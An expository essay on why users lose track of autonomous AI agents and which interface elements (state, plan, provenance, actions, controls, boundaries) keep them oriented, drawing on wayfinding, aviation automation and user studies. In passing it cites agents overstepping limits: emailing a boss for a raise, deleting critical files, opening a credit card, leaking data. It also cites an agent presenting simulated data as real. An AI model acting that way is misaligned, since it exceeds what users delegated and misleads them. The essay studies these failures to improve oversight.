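# How users lose track of autonomous AI agents, and the interface elements that keep them oriented

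## Agents, and what it takes to stay oriented

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a user and works towards it in several steps, choosing and taking the actions itself. People use agents to write software, book travel, sort files and gather material for reports. Handing over work this way is convenient, but much of it then happens out of the user's sight. Someone who comes back to the screen after half an hour may be unable to tell what the agent has changed, what it will do next or how to stop it. The question of what designers should put on the screen to prevent this is fairly new, but there is older research behind it on how people find their way around cities and, later, around linked documents.

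### How a run proceeds

Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text in response to text. The surrounding software gives the model tools, which *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan et al., 2024) describes as the agent's sensors and effectors. Sensors let the agent perceive part of the world, and effectors let it change part of the world. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file, clicking a button or sending a message. A run is all the work from the user's request until the agent stops or hands back control.

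Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a downloads folder of 400 files. The agent starts with a plan: list the files, sort them by kind, make a subfolder for each kind, and delete the duplicates. It then makes a tool call to list the folder's contents. The software runs the call and adds the result, 400 file names, to the model's input for the next step. Eleven of the names are just strings of digits, so the next calls open those files. Another call creates a folder for invoices, and another tries to move sixty files into it, but one move fails because a file with the same name is already there. The plan didn't cover this, so the model uses the error message to work out what to do next. It might rename the new file, or treat the older one as a duplicate and delete it. The cycle continues until the model writes a closing message instead of another call, or until the surrounding software stops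 the run.

The plan in this example was a guess, because the agent had not yet listed the folder's contents, and any result along the way could lead the agent to depart from it. A user who has read nothing since the plan knows only what the agent intended forty steps ago. Watching one run also doesn't teach the user what the next will look like. Bansal and colleagues note that the sequence of actions can differ between runs even when developers remove the randomness from the model's output, because the environment changes in response to what the agent does.

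Users had little trouble keeping track of older assistants. A request to set an alarm for eight o'clock triggered one ready-made skill, and the assistant did not change its plan based on the result. An agent may take tens or hundreds of actions, some in fractions of a second or in parallel, and may pass parts of the job to other agents that have different permissions and information. Runs can now last for hours, longer than most people will watch.

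Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages storage on a server and deletes files nobody has opened for a while. Some turn out to be critical project documents that the user had meant to look through first, and recovering them is complicated and may fail. In another of their cases, an agent booking a holiday on a fixed budget writes to the user's boss to ask for a raise, since a larger budget would allow a better trip. These are thought experiments, but they involve nothing beyond the loop just described. Each step follows from the one before, and the user learns of the result too late to have a say in it.

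### Finding one's way in places and in documents

Hochmair (2002), in *The Wayfinding Metaphor*, credits the American architect Kevin Lynch with the first use of the word "wayfinding", in 1960. Until the late 1970s, researchers spoke mostly of spatial orientation, meaning a person's ability to determine where they are. Orientation is static, so a traveller can know she is in Terminal 2 without knowing how to reach gate 40. Wayfinding also includes movement, and in the 1980s researchers came to treat it as a kind of problem solving. Hochmair reports that Arthur and Passini divided it in 1992 into three connected processes: deciding and forming a plan, turning the decisions into behaviour, and taking in information from the surroundings.

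A passenger in an airport does all this without much thought. She finds her position from a sign or a map, picks a route, watches for signs that she is still on it, and recognises the gate by the number over the desk. If any one of these steps fails, she may have trouble reaching the gate even if the others succeed.

To be lost, a person also needs to be going somewhere. Montello's *Geographic Orientation & Disorientation* (UXPA Magazine, 2009) describes a tourist strolling aimlessly before dinner. He cannot be lost, because he does not care where he is, but he becomes lost when he decides to return to his hotel and realises he is unsure of the way. On this account, people are lost when they *believe* they lack the knowledge needed to reach a goal, regardless of where they actually are. They do not ask for help until they feel uncertain.

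Some places are easier to navigate than others. Montello cites four influences that Weisman identified in 1981: how far one can see from one spot to another, how distinct the parts look, how complicated the layout is, and what signs there are. The user of an agent has hardly any of these except the signs. Users can't look ahead to see where a run is going, so the designer has to provide the cues they need.

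The idea reached software through hypertext, which is text in separate pieces joined by links that a reader can follow, as on the web. Conklin's 1987 survey of hypertext systems, *Hypertext*, named two difficulties that might ultimately limit hypertext's usefulness. One was the mental effort of keeping several trails going at once. The other was the disorientation problem, "the tendency to lose one's sense of location and direction in a nonlinear document". Readers had to know where they were in the network and how to get to some other place that they knew, or thought, existed in it. A reader who has lost a passage in an ordinary text can search earlier or later, but a network of a thousand pieces offers many more directions, and people can forget that some of the information is there at all. *User Interface Issues*, a chapter on hypertext interfaces, adds that readers also need to know where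 they came from.

Conklin's contemporaries had two main remedies for disorientation, search and a map of the network, but he thought a map was insufficient by itself. Large numbers of pieces and links, frequent changes, slow controls and items that looked too similar could together make it practically impossible for a map to eliminate disorientation. He printed a map from a system called Intermedia that was already tangled, though it covered only about a tenth of the documents assembled for an English literature course. The Electronic Labyrinth's *Disorientation* is more optimistic, saying that the effect is worst in badly designed systems and that headers and similar aids remove much of it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because headers help readers identify the page they are on, while Conklin was worried about how readers grasp a large and changing whole.

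Montello calls disorientation in software strictly metaphorical, because the web has no compass directions and no distances except the number of links. Benyon, in the *PsychNology Journal*, observes that people can jump from one part of an information space to another, which is physically impossible in a building. Hochmair nevertheless holds that the core idea of wayfinding applies to the web. In his dissertation, he reduces wayfinding to five axioms, including that the traveller has a goal, meets decision points and moves towards the goal. He then presents two versions of a formal model, one for an airport and one for the web, and argues that both satisfy the axioms.

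### Measuring lostness, and why the measure fails for agents

If readers of hypertext get lost, one would like to know how badly. Smith (1996), in *Towards a practical measure of hypertext usability*, derived ratings of lostness, efficiency and confidence from the paths that people took through a system, and calibrated them against a study of users' attitudes and against verbal and video records of the sessions. The lostness score is still in circulation. Nkoom (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, a proposal for evaluating AI-assisted searches for a home, gives it as

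L = √((N/S − 1)² + (R/N − 1)²)

Here N is the number of different pages the user visits, S is the total number of visits (including repeats), and R is the minimum number of pages the task requires. The first term grows as the user revisits pages, and the second grows as the user opens pages the task doesn't need. A user who visits only the required pages, once each, has N = S = R and scores 0.

Suppose a task requires 4 pages, and a user makes 16 visits to 8 different pages. Then N/S and R/N are both 0.5, each bracket comes to −0.5, the squares sum to 0.5, and L is about 0.71. Nkoom treats any score above 0.4 as a sign of disorientation, so this user would count as lost.

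The score can exceed 1, although Nkoom also describes the scale as running from 0 to 1. A user who needs 2 pages, opens 12 different pages and makes 48 visits in total scores 1.12. The score stays below √2, or about 1.41, as long as people visit at least as many different pages as the task requires. Someone who gives up on the opening page of a four-page task (N = 1, S = 1, R = 4) scores 3, which is strangely high for a person who has barely navigated.

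The lostness formula has a more basic problem than scale when applied to agents, because it counts only the user's own moves. In hypertext, each wrong click by the reader raised S and perhaps N. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder opens one window once and needs only that window, so N, S and R all equal 1 and lostness is 0 whatever the agent does to the 400 files. Counting the agent's steps instead would measure the agent's route rather than the user's understanding. The score would be 0 for a direct route even if the user had no idea what the agent had done, and it would rise when the agent doubled back even if the user had followed every step.

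Nkoom does see a use for the lostness measure in AI products, when a buyer leaves the conversation with the AI for the older page of listings and filters. She writes that lostness often rises sharply there, but by then the buyer is navigating pages again.

Another difference is that an agent changes the environment its user has to navigate, whereas one of Hochmair's axioms is "No Impact on Environment". Finding a gate doesn't change the airport, and a lost walker can usually retrace her steps because the streets are still the same. After an agent tidies a folder, the folder is no longer arranged as the user remembers it. Conklin thought that frequent change in the network was one of the conditions that would keep a map from working, and agents make such changes as part of their ordinary work.

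Montello's point about belief also matters more with agents. A walker who has gone the wrong way will sooner or later reach a street they didn't expect. The user of an agent may read its closing message, feel no doubt, and discover a week later that a document is missing. Until then, nothing has made the user feel lost. The discovery is an automation surprise, which happens when an automated system turns out to have done something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

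### Six questions, and a rival list

The user of an agent is like a passenger who has given a taxi driver an address. The passenger does not steer, but has reason to ask where the car is now, which way it will go next, how the driver knows that the bridge is closed, what stops the driver has already made, how to get the driver to pull over, and how far the driver may go on the passenger's money. Six interface elements let a user answer the corresponding questions about an agent. The table lists them beside the five questions that Bansal and colleagues think a user needs answered.

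| Interface element | The user's question | Nearest question in Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | What is the agent doing now: working, waiting, blocked, stopped or finished? | What is the agent currently doing? |
| Plan | What steps does the agent intend to take? | What is the agent about to do? |
| Provenance | Where did this information come from, what happened to it on the way, and did anyone check it? | None of its own; sources come up under "Was the goal achieved?" |
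| Completed actions | What has the agent done and changed? | Were there any side effects or changes to the environment? |
| Controls | How can I approve, pause, redirect, stop, take over or undo the work? | None of its own; interruption comes up under "What can the agent do?" |
| Operational boundaries | What may the agent reach or do, and does anything enforce the limit? | What can the agent do? |
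| None | | Was the goal achieved? |

Bansal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, based their list on earlier research and their own experience building agents, and they call it a starting point. Its guiding idea is "common ground", a term from the psychology of conversation for the knowledge and assumptions two parties must share to understand each other. The list therefore covers communication in both directions. Besides the five questions about the agent, it has three about what the user must tell the agent (the goal, the preferences, what to do differently next time) and four general difficulties, such as how much detail to give and how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour.

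The absence of a separate question about provenance matters more than it may seem to. Bansal and colleagues describe asking ChatGPT to chart some features from a public dataset about leaves. ChatGPT could sometimes browse the web, but the command line where it ran its code had no internet access, so it charted simulated data instead of fetching the real data. They treat the episode as a problem of capabilities, which is a fair account of the cause. But a person looking at the chart needs to know where the data came from. She could know everything about which tools have internet access and still mistake these points for measurements of leaves.

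They treat control as an overall aim, which may be why no question is devoted to it. Permission comes up under what the agent is about to do, intervention under what it is doing, and safe interruption under what it can do. A designer could answer all five questions about the agent in full and still ship a product without a stop button.

The question "What can the agent do?" also does not separate ability from permission. In another example from Bansal and colleagues, which they place under the user's preferences, a user tells an agent not to share some sensitive personal data, and the agent puts the data into a shared document anyway. No software prevented it from doing so. It matters a great deal to the user whether a limit is only an instruction or is enforced by software, and only a question about boundaries makes clear which it is.

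The two lists are closer on changes to the environment. Bansal and colleagues care most about changes that are surprising, irreversible or contrary to social norms, such as an agent opening a credit card in the user's name to get a cheaper flight. But users also need a record of unsurprising changes, for example to find last year's tax return after an agent has tidied the folder it was in.

The largest gap in the six elements is that they don't establish whether the agent achieved the goal. An interface can correctly show that the run has finished and list every move and deletion without showing whether the folder is tidy in the way the user meant. For larger jobs, this is hard to determine. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page literature survey that contains nothing by a certain author. The user would need to know whether the agent checked everywhere that author might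 have published. A list of completed searches would help, but the user would still have to judge whether the searches were thorough enough.

The six elements don't cover competence either. Boundaries specify what an agent may do but not how well it does it. With the same permissions, an agent may produce a proof of a theorem on Monday without checking it, then produce a different proof on Tuesday and verify it with a separate program. The elements also cover little of what the user has to convey. If an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and picks a resort far from the meeting, a clear plan lets the user catch the mistake and controls let the user correct it, but neither helps the user state the trip's purpose properly in the first place.

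Neither list includes the agent's reasons as a separate item. Bansal and colleagues mention research on explaining why a planning program included a certain action when they discuss plans. In the list of six elements, reasons have to be part of the plan or the trace, which is the step-by-step account of a run that the interface shows or keeps. The user whose agent wrote to the boss could have watched the message go out, word by word, and still not known what it had to do with a holiday.

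## What losing track of an agent means, and how it happens

Behavioral disorientation is a user's inability to say, accurately enough to act on it, what an agent is doing, why, what it has done, what it will do next or how to intervene. A user can lose track of an agent in only some of these respects, for example by seeing every move it makes but not the reason for it. Behavioral disorientation is not an established term, but researchers have studied parts of the same condition under other names, several of which come from work on airline pilots.

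How much a user needs to know depends on what she has to decide. If her agent is tidying a downloads folder, she doesn't need to know which file it has open. But if she keeps two copies of her thesis there on purpose, she needs to know before the agent starts deleting duplicates.

### Distrust, error, loss of control and technical ignorance

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. They first reviewed the marketing of 102 commercial agents and found three broad promises: to operate other software for the user, to make things such as slide decks, and to gather and analyse information. They then wrote a task for each promise. Participants had to plan a three-day holiday, prepare slides for a ten-minute talk, or work out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional growth. Each person attempted two of the tasks while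 thinking aloud on an hour-long video call. Of the 62 attempts, 29 used OpenAI's Operator and 33 used Manus, another general-purpose agent.

The tasks were deliberately easy, and participants mostly managed them and liked the agents. Shome and colleagues nevertheless found five barriers, only some of which involve disorientation. The agents did not behave as users expected, relied on trust they had not earned, suited only one style of collaboration, produced more communication than users could handle, and failed to recognise their own limits.

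A user can distrust an agent and still understand what it is doing. One participant did not want to give an agent his Google account details, and he could have refused even if he had known exactly what the agent would do with them. Another said he would plan his trip by hand first and then compare, which is a sensible way to use a tool he doubts and involves no confusion about what it is doing. A user who trusts an agent can also easily lose track of it, because they have less reason to check.

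Loss of control is harder to separate from losing track, because knowing how to intervene is part of the definition. Users have lost control if they have no working way to intervene, and have lost track if they don't know that a control exists or what it would do. A woman who watched an agent delete her email, and whose stop commands from her phone had no effect, had lost control but knew what was happening. Manus, by contrast, accepted new instructions during a run and displayed a message inviting them, but some participants missed the message, and others held back because they feared that a new prompt would derail the work.

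A user also doesn't need to understand the technology to keep track of an agent. One participant was surprised that Manus built her slides in HTML, the language of web pages, but she could know that it was making slides without being able to read the code. Unfamiliar vocabulary did disorient another participant, who found phrases such as "clicking element" in the log and could not tell whether the agent was malfunctioning or the words were just jargon.

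Knowing more about AI may not do much to protect users from losing track of an agent. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance improved people's results on reasoning tasks but led them to overestimate their own abilities. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. They were solving problems with an assistant, not supervising an agent, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

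That leaves the agent's own errors, which are the most tempting thing to confuse with disorientation, because people usually discover the two together.

### Three cases

A user can keep track of an agent even when it makes a mistake. Suppose she reads the agent's plan, follows the trace, and sees the agent put a hotel receipt in the folder for unpaid invoices. She recognises the mistake and moves the receipt back.

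In a harder case, the user sees the same move but does not realise that the document is a receipt, and later pays the hotel twice. She is still oriented under the definition, because she can say correctly what the agent did, why it did it and how to reverse it. This seems right, since she lacked knowledge of the document, and no further information about the run would have supplied it. The result would be different if the trace had shown that the agent checked the document when it had only read the file name, because her picture of the run itself would then be false.

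Users can lose track of an agent without realizing it. When Operator ran into trouble while controlling its browser, it generally froze without an error message, and many participants did not notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. If asked "What is it doing now?", he would have answered promptly but incorrectly. Montello's test depends on what the traveller believes, so by that test he was not lost. He still meets the definition of behavioral disorientation, under which a user is oriented only if his picture of what the agent is doing is accurate.

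Researchers therefore can't measure disorientation by asking people whether they feel lost. They have to ask questions about the run to which they already know the answers. Satisfaction ratings can't replace those questions, because people can't mark a product down for a failure they haven't noticed. Shome and colleagues gave their participants the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. Average scores ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making slides with Manus, although 14 of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error. The ratings do reflect some trouble, since slide-making websites frequently blocked Operator during the task with the lowest score.

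The remaining case is the user who would rather not know. "I just want the thing done," a participant said, adding that he did not necessarily want to know how. Such a user is better described as disoriented only when he could not get an accurate answer in time even if he looked for one. If being unable to say at a given moment what the agent is doing were enough, he would be disoriented throughout every run, as would anyone who stepped away. A user who ignores a clear and current display is uninformed by choice. But if the display is useless, or if the agent can finish deleting a folder before he finds the right panel, he is disoriented even if he is content not to know.

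The same participant shows how quickly not wanting to know can become a problem. When he asked the agent to remove a block of text from one slide, the edit seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides, and he could not understand why it had got "so caught up on that". At another point he wondered whether switching off the display of its reasoning would make the agent work faster. Like Montello's tourist, who is content until he has somewhere to go, he did not need an account of the run until he wanted to change something.

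### What pilots wanted to know

Airline pilots had much the same difficulty by the 1980s, when computers took over a large part of flying. A flight management system has different modes for holding an altitude, following a programmed route and descending. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input. Caps lock, for example, switches a keyboard between two modes. Typing a password with caps lock on is a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one.

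Wiener (1989) reported that pilots were generally enthusiastic about aircraft with the new automated cockpits, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, crew errors and their ability to manage the flight. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) extended a list of Wiener's with questions and complaints they had heard from crews. The extended list includes these questions: What is it doing now? What will it do next? Why did it do this? How did I get into this mode? How do I stop this machine from doing this? It also includes the remark that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

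These questions correspond closely to the definition of behavioral disorientation and to four of the six interface elements: current state, plan, completed actions and controls. Pilots did not ask about the other two, which are where the system got its information and what it was allowed to do. An autopilot doesn't gather information from unfamiliar websites and can't spend money.

Woods and Sarter, drawing on Sarter, Woods and Billings's 1997 handbook chapter *Automation surprises*, describe how an automation surprise develops. It begins when what the crew believe the system will do differs from what it is set up to do. The cause can be a mode error or an indirect mode change, in which the system switches mode without a command, based on its internal logic, its interpretation of the pilots' earlier inputs and the conditions it senses. The crew generally miss the mistake on the system's status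 displays and discover it only when the aircraft passes the point where it should have begun to descend, or flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover.

Such surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Agents meet the first of these conditions by definition. Designers can improve the feedback considerably, but they have less influence over what users understand.

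The comparison with pilots has limits. Pilots train for a particular type of aircraft before flying it with passengers. Woods and Sarter credit the skill of crews, along with the policies and workarounds that airlines build around awkward equipment, with preventing most breakdowns in coordination from becoming accidents. Someone opening an agent for the first time has no such training or support. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the trained operators of fixed-function automation studied in older research from the ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks to agents in everyday language.

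The autopilot's fixed functions matter as much as the pilots' training. An autopilot has a finite set of modes, each named and described in the manual, so "How did I get into this mode?" has an answer that someone could look up. An agent that cannot move a file may instead write a small program to do it, which no manual describes. Yet airlines struggled to teach even a finite list of modes. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots learned a certain number of basic modes in training and the rest on scheduled flights. The cockpit research is therefore good evidence that capable, motivated people lose track of automation, but a poor guide to how often users of agents will do so.

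### One label for two states

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann described this kind of confusion mathematically, treating the machine and the user's model of it as two state machines. A state machine consists of the states something can be in, such as a lamp's on and off, and rules for how events, such as pressing the switch, move it from one state to another. A user's model of a complicated machine merges some of the machine's states. This is usually harmless, and nobody could use a complicated machine without doing it, but the model is inadequate when it merges states that the task requires the user to distinguish.

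Suppose an agent looks for duplicates in a folder of 400 files. It reads the files and then deletes the ones it classifies as redundant. The screen shows the word "working" and a stop button during both steps.

| What the agent is doing | Label on the screen | Result of pressing stop | Label on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; all 400 files are present | Working | The agent halts; all 400 files are present | Stopped |
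| Deleting; some files are gone | Working | The agent halts; some files are gone | Stopped |

The machine has four states here, but a user who relies on the labels thinks it has two, "working" and "stopped". Pressing stop can either leave her free to close the laptop or leave her with files to recover, perhaps before an automatic process permanently deletes them. Pressing stop is right in both cases, but in the second she mistakenly does nothing afterwards because she believes there is nothing left to do.

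In symbols, let *m*(*s*) be the label that the user attaches to a machine state *s*, and let *c*(*s*) be what she needs to know about that state, which in this example is whether any files are missing. Her model is adequate only if, for every pair of states *s* and *t*,

if *m*(*s*) = *m*(*t*), then *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*).

Reading and deleting have the same *m* and a different *c*, so the model fails.

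This condition must also hold for the states that follow the user's actions. For example, the agent may have sent a batch of deletions to an online storage service that has not yet started on them. All 400 files are still present, as they were while the agent was reading, but stopping the agent no longer stops the deletions because the service has already received them. A display that accurately counted the missing files would show zero in both states, so the user could not use it to predict what the stop button would do.

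Replacing "working" with "reading" and "deleting" helps, but the agent switches from one to the other by itself, much as an autopilot makes an indirect mode change. The user may see "reading", reach for the stop button, and press it half a second after the first deletion. She would then remember the wrong label, so the display after the stop also has to show whether the agent was reading or deleting, for instance with "Stopped, 12 files deleted".

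Other distinctions can stay hidden from some users. Reading file names and reading file contents are different states, but pressing stop during either leaves all 400 files in place, so a user who is worried about losing files can treat them as one. A lawyer with confidential papers in the folder needs to tell them apart, because a file's contents enter the language model's input once the agent opens it. The same display of the same machine can therefore be good enough or not, depending on who is using it and for what.

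The formal account fits autopilots better than agents. Engineers can list an autopilot's modes and the rules for moving between them, then check every pair of states. Nobody can list every action open to an agent that writes its own programs, and its next action depends on text the model hasn't produced yet. A designer can still group actions by their consequences, such as reading, making a change the user can undo, making one the user can't undo, and sending something to another person. Checking these groups can expose a bad label, but it can't guarantee that the labels cover everything the agent might do or prevent a user from seeing "deleting" and assuming that the files go to the recycle bin.

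### How users lose the thread

Users run agents in the background partly by choice. Participants in the study by Shome and colleagues found Operator slow, and many said they could search the web faster themselves. They also said speed would matter less if the agent could work while they did something else. This is a reasonable way to use a slow agent, but the user is then not watching when the agent makes a mistake.

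Users can also lose track of an agent that goes a long time without involving them, even if it works in full view for that whole hour or more. An agent working out of sight may still stop every few minutes for approval, which at least gives the user a chance to update her understanding of the run. Wang and colleagues consider the length of the gaps between points of involvement the main thing that changes when an agent gets more autonomy. During these gaps, the agent acts directly on the user's files and accounts, and on other people, and the user can observe, approve or reverse less of what it does.

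Simões-Marques calls the lack of continuous feedback the "open-loop gap". He argues that an agent may make hundreds of decisions before it presents a result, and he objects to progress displays that show only that the system is busy. He bases his argument on other people's research and reports no experiment of his own. But the folder example supports his objection, because the status "working" was accurate throughout and still misled the user.

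Users sometimes lose track of an agent because it changes its plan without telling them, as when the folder-tidying agent responds to a clash of file names by deleting the older file. A user who read the original plan may then be wrong about what the agent is doing, and more confident than someone who never read a plan.

There is little evidence of this mechanism in agents. Simões-Marques illustrates "intent drift", a term taken from another paper, with a hypothetical medical agent that misreads laboratory results and changes a patient's monitoring schedule. If the system does not show the reason for the change, the error may go unnoticed until the patient is seriously harmed. Wang and colleagues report a real case of slow drift, in which customers talked an agent running a vending business into giving away its stock over three weeks. Neither example shows how often an agent departs from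 a plan that its user has read.

Users can also lose track of an agent that shows them everything it does. Manus displayed a detailed log of every action with a text summary, a live view of its computer and a progress checklist. Some participants were delighted with this, and some ignored it. Others wanted to follow the log, which one described as "just non-stop spewing," but couldn't because the important steps were buried in identically formatted paragraphs that went by too fast to check.

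Woods and Sarter describe a related mistake in accident reviews. Reviewers who know how a flight ended tend to say that all the necessary data was available and wonder why nobody put it together, but the crew had to find that data among everything else while flying the aircraft. Woods and Sarter also observe that people have more information to process when something goes wrong, so a demanding interface is most burdensome then. Similarly, a long trace may be bearable when nothing is at stake, but the user still has to search through it when they need one fact quickly.

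Operator, by contrast, showed users too little. It displayed a pulsing circle while it processed a request, then showed its answer all at once. Participants liked the uncluttered screen, but when the agent froze they had little information to diagnose the problem. The two products differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle how much an interface should display, but it does show that people can lose track of a run whether they have a detailed log or almost none.

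Participants guessed at what the display didn't show. They blamed Operator's failures on incompatible websites, security settings on their own computers, or their own mistakes. Many assumed the agent had misunderstood them and kept rewriting their prompts until the interviewer stepped in, but better wording could not help when a website was blocking the agent. This meets the full definition of disorientation because the users misunderstood what was happening and acted on that misunderstanding.

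Wrong mental models were also common before anything broke. Some participants thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Operator asked people to press a "Take Over" button, which gave them control of the browser, so they could sign in to Google Slides. One woman thought she was being asked to make the slides herself, and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". She had read the words on the screen correctly, but she didn't know how the work was divided between her and the agent, and the button didn't make this clear.

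Simões-Marques also names this side of the problem, calling it the "metacognitive gap", but he defines the term in two ways. In one definition, users overestimate how well they understand and control a process. In the other, people's trust in the agent does not match its internal uncertainty, often because it writes so fluently. The distinction matters because a display of the agent's uncertainty might correct excessive trust in an answer, but it would not have helped the woman with the slides understand what "Take Over" meant.

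### Published incidents

Usability studies usually cover people's first hour with an agent, on tasks where little can go wrong. Wang and colleagues studied failures serious enough for someone to publish. They used two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the source reports and excluded 255 candidates that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure in the interaction between an agent and people, which left 695 incidents.

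Wang and colleagues derived the categories from the incidents themselves. Two researchers wrote short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 of the incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups through more than sixteen rounds. Both then independently coded the same 139 incidents and mostly agreed. The result is a list of 12 failure modes. The team also sorted every incident by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user was involved in every contribution the agent made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed.

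| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 | 38 |
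| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what users understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
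| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or take over does not restore control | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user now wants | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 44 |
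| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or skills of their own | 49 | 5 | 54 |

The totals exceed 695 because one incident can belong to several modes. Limited visibility is the closest mode to behavioral disorientation, but it is narrower because it leaves out why the agent acts and how the user can intervene. Unclear provenance, insufficient control and boundary violation each partly overlap with behavioral disorientation.

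"Agent" also has a broader meaning in this taxonomy than elsewhere, because Wang and colleagues included low-autonomy systems, many of them chatbots, as a baseline. In the 184 low-autonomy provenance incidents, the typical failure was a single piece of content with a false source, such as an article attributed to a newspaper that had never published it. The agent took the lead in only 40 of the 224 provenance incidents, compared with 91 boundary violation incidents and 54 in which there was no timely chance to intervene.

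These figures count published reports and do not measure how common each problem is. Wang and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about how often the failures occur in use. The collections may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. The search was also incomplete. The researchers screened 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 more qualifying incidents. If the same proportion held across all 2,775, the search missed roughly 230. All 23 fit the existing modes, which gives some support to the categories but not to the counts.

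The figure of 38 for limited visibility, about one incident in eighteen, is especially likely to understate the problem. A user who never finds out what an agent did has nothing to report, and journalists who write about a deleted database seldom describe what was on the screen at the time. Woods and Sarter found a similar pattern in aviation, which they compared to a funnel. They saw coordination problems directly when they observed crews in full simulations. In everyday flying, such problems occurred occasionally, mostly with no significant consequence, and only a few contributed to near misses or accidents. Published incidents likewise come from the narrow end of the funnel, where the few problems with significant consequences are found.

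The taxonomy is more useful for showing what forms failures take. All 12 failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but they look different at each level. Poor visibility at low autonomy usually meant that a user had missed a single action or setting, while at high autonomy the user could lose sight of the whole course of the work, including instructions still waiting to run. Some of this difference may be due to when the incidents happened, since they span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones are mostly from the later years.

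Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's configuration as well as its underlying model. The incidents make this plausible, since an agent that can only look up egg prices can't buy eggs. But the corpus has no cases of the same model doing the same task under different configurations, so it can't be used to separate the effect of the configuration from that of the model. The researchers propose, but did not run, an evaluation that would keep the model and task the same, vary the configuration, and check whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

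## Current state: what the agent is doing now

An agent's current state has three parts that a single "working" indicator merges. The first is the run's status, which may be working, waiting for the user, blocked by something else, stopped or finished. The second is the current action, such as moving an invoice, and the third is that action's place in the whole task, such as file 212 of 400. Separate labels for reading and deleting, as in the folder example, describe only the action.

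A user who knows only the agent's current action, its progress, or whether it is waiting for her can infer little about the other two. If she sees only that the agent is moving an invoice, she doesn't know how much longer the task will take. Aேcounter reading "file 212 of 400" shows progress, but she can't tell from it that the agent stopped there an hour ago because it needs her password.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) made similar distinctions. Their list of 21 design considerations has separate entries for the run's status, the description of the current action and the presentation of the plan. They reviewed eleven agents that operate ordinary software by clicking, scrolling and typing, and revised their findings after interviewing eight practitioners. They then tested the list with 20 users of a mock agent that a researcher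 secretly operated, and found nothing to add.

### Losing track while watching

Liang and colleagues came close to testing whether users who watch the screen know what the agent is currently doing. They asked 14 employees of a large technology company to design an agent for a coffee chain's website and then run it. Each session was a video call of about 90 minutes, split equally between training, the exercise and an interview. The agents worked on the live website, in a real account with payment details. The screen showed the webpage on the left and a chat panel with the agent's messages beside it. Participants chose whether the panel showed each action's name, a description or the agent's reasoning, and whether the page highlighted each action for five seconds before the agent took it.

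Although the 14 users watched the agent closely, seven lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. One looked at a motionless page and asked, "Did it already pick and it's waiting for the page to load?" Another had switched off the highlighting and didn't notice the agent put four croissants in the cart. A third expected one item at the checkout and found four.

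Participants had trouble partly because they had to watch both the page and the panel. Seven struggled to follow the two together, and one gave up on the panel. Seven paused the agent to catch up, although the designers had intended the pause button for steering it.

More technical detail did not always help. The tool had a debugging view that included the page's accessibility tree, a structured text description of its buttons, links and headings. Six participants found this kind of material hard to interpret. One of them mistook the accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. The mistake is understandable, since both are blocks of text beside the agent's actions.

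The participants were not typical users. They had designed the agents themselves, which should have made the behaviour easier to follow, but they were also learning an unfamiliar tool under time pressure, and some had chosen to hide information they later missed. Liang and colleagues regard their results as hypotheses to test in controlled studies. The count of seven doesn't show how often the public loses track of agents, but it does make it hard to blame the problem entirely on inattention.

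### How software represents a run's status

Any status display relies on some record of the run's state. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, is a useful example because the states it defines are public. It lets one program hand a task to an agent that another company may have built. The program on the user's side, called the client, can't inspect the agent's inner workings, so it depends on the state the agent reports.

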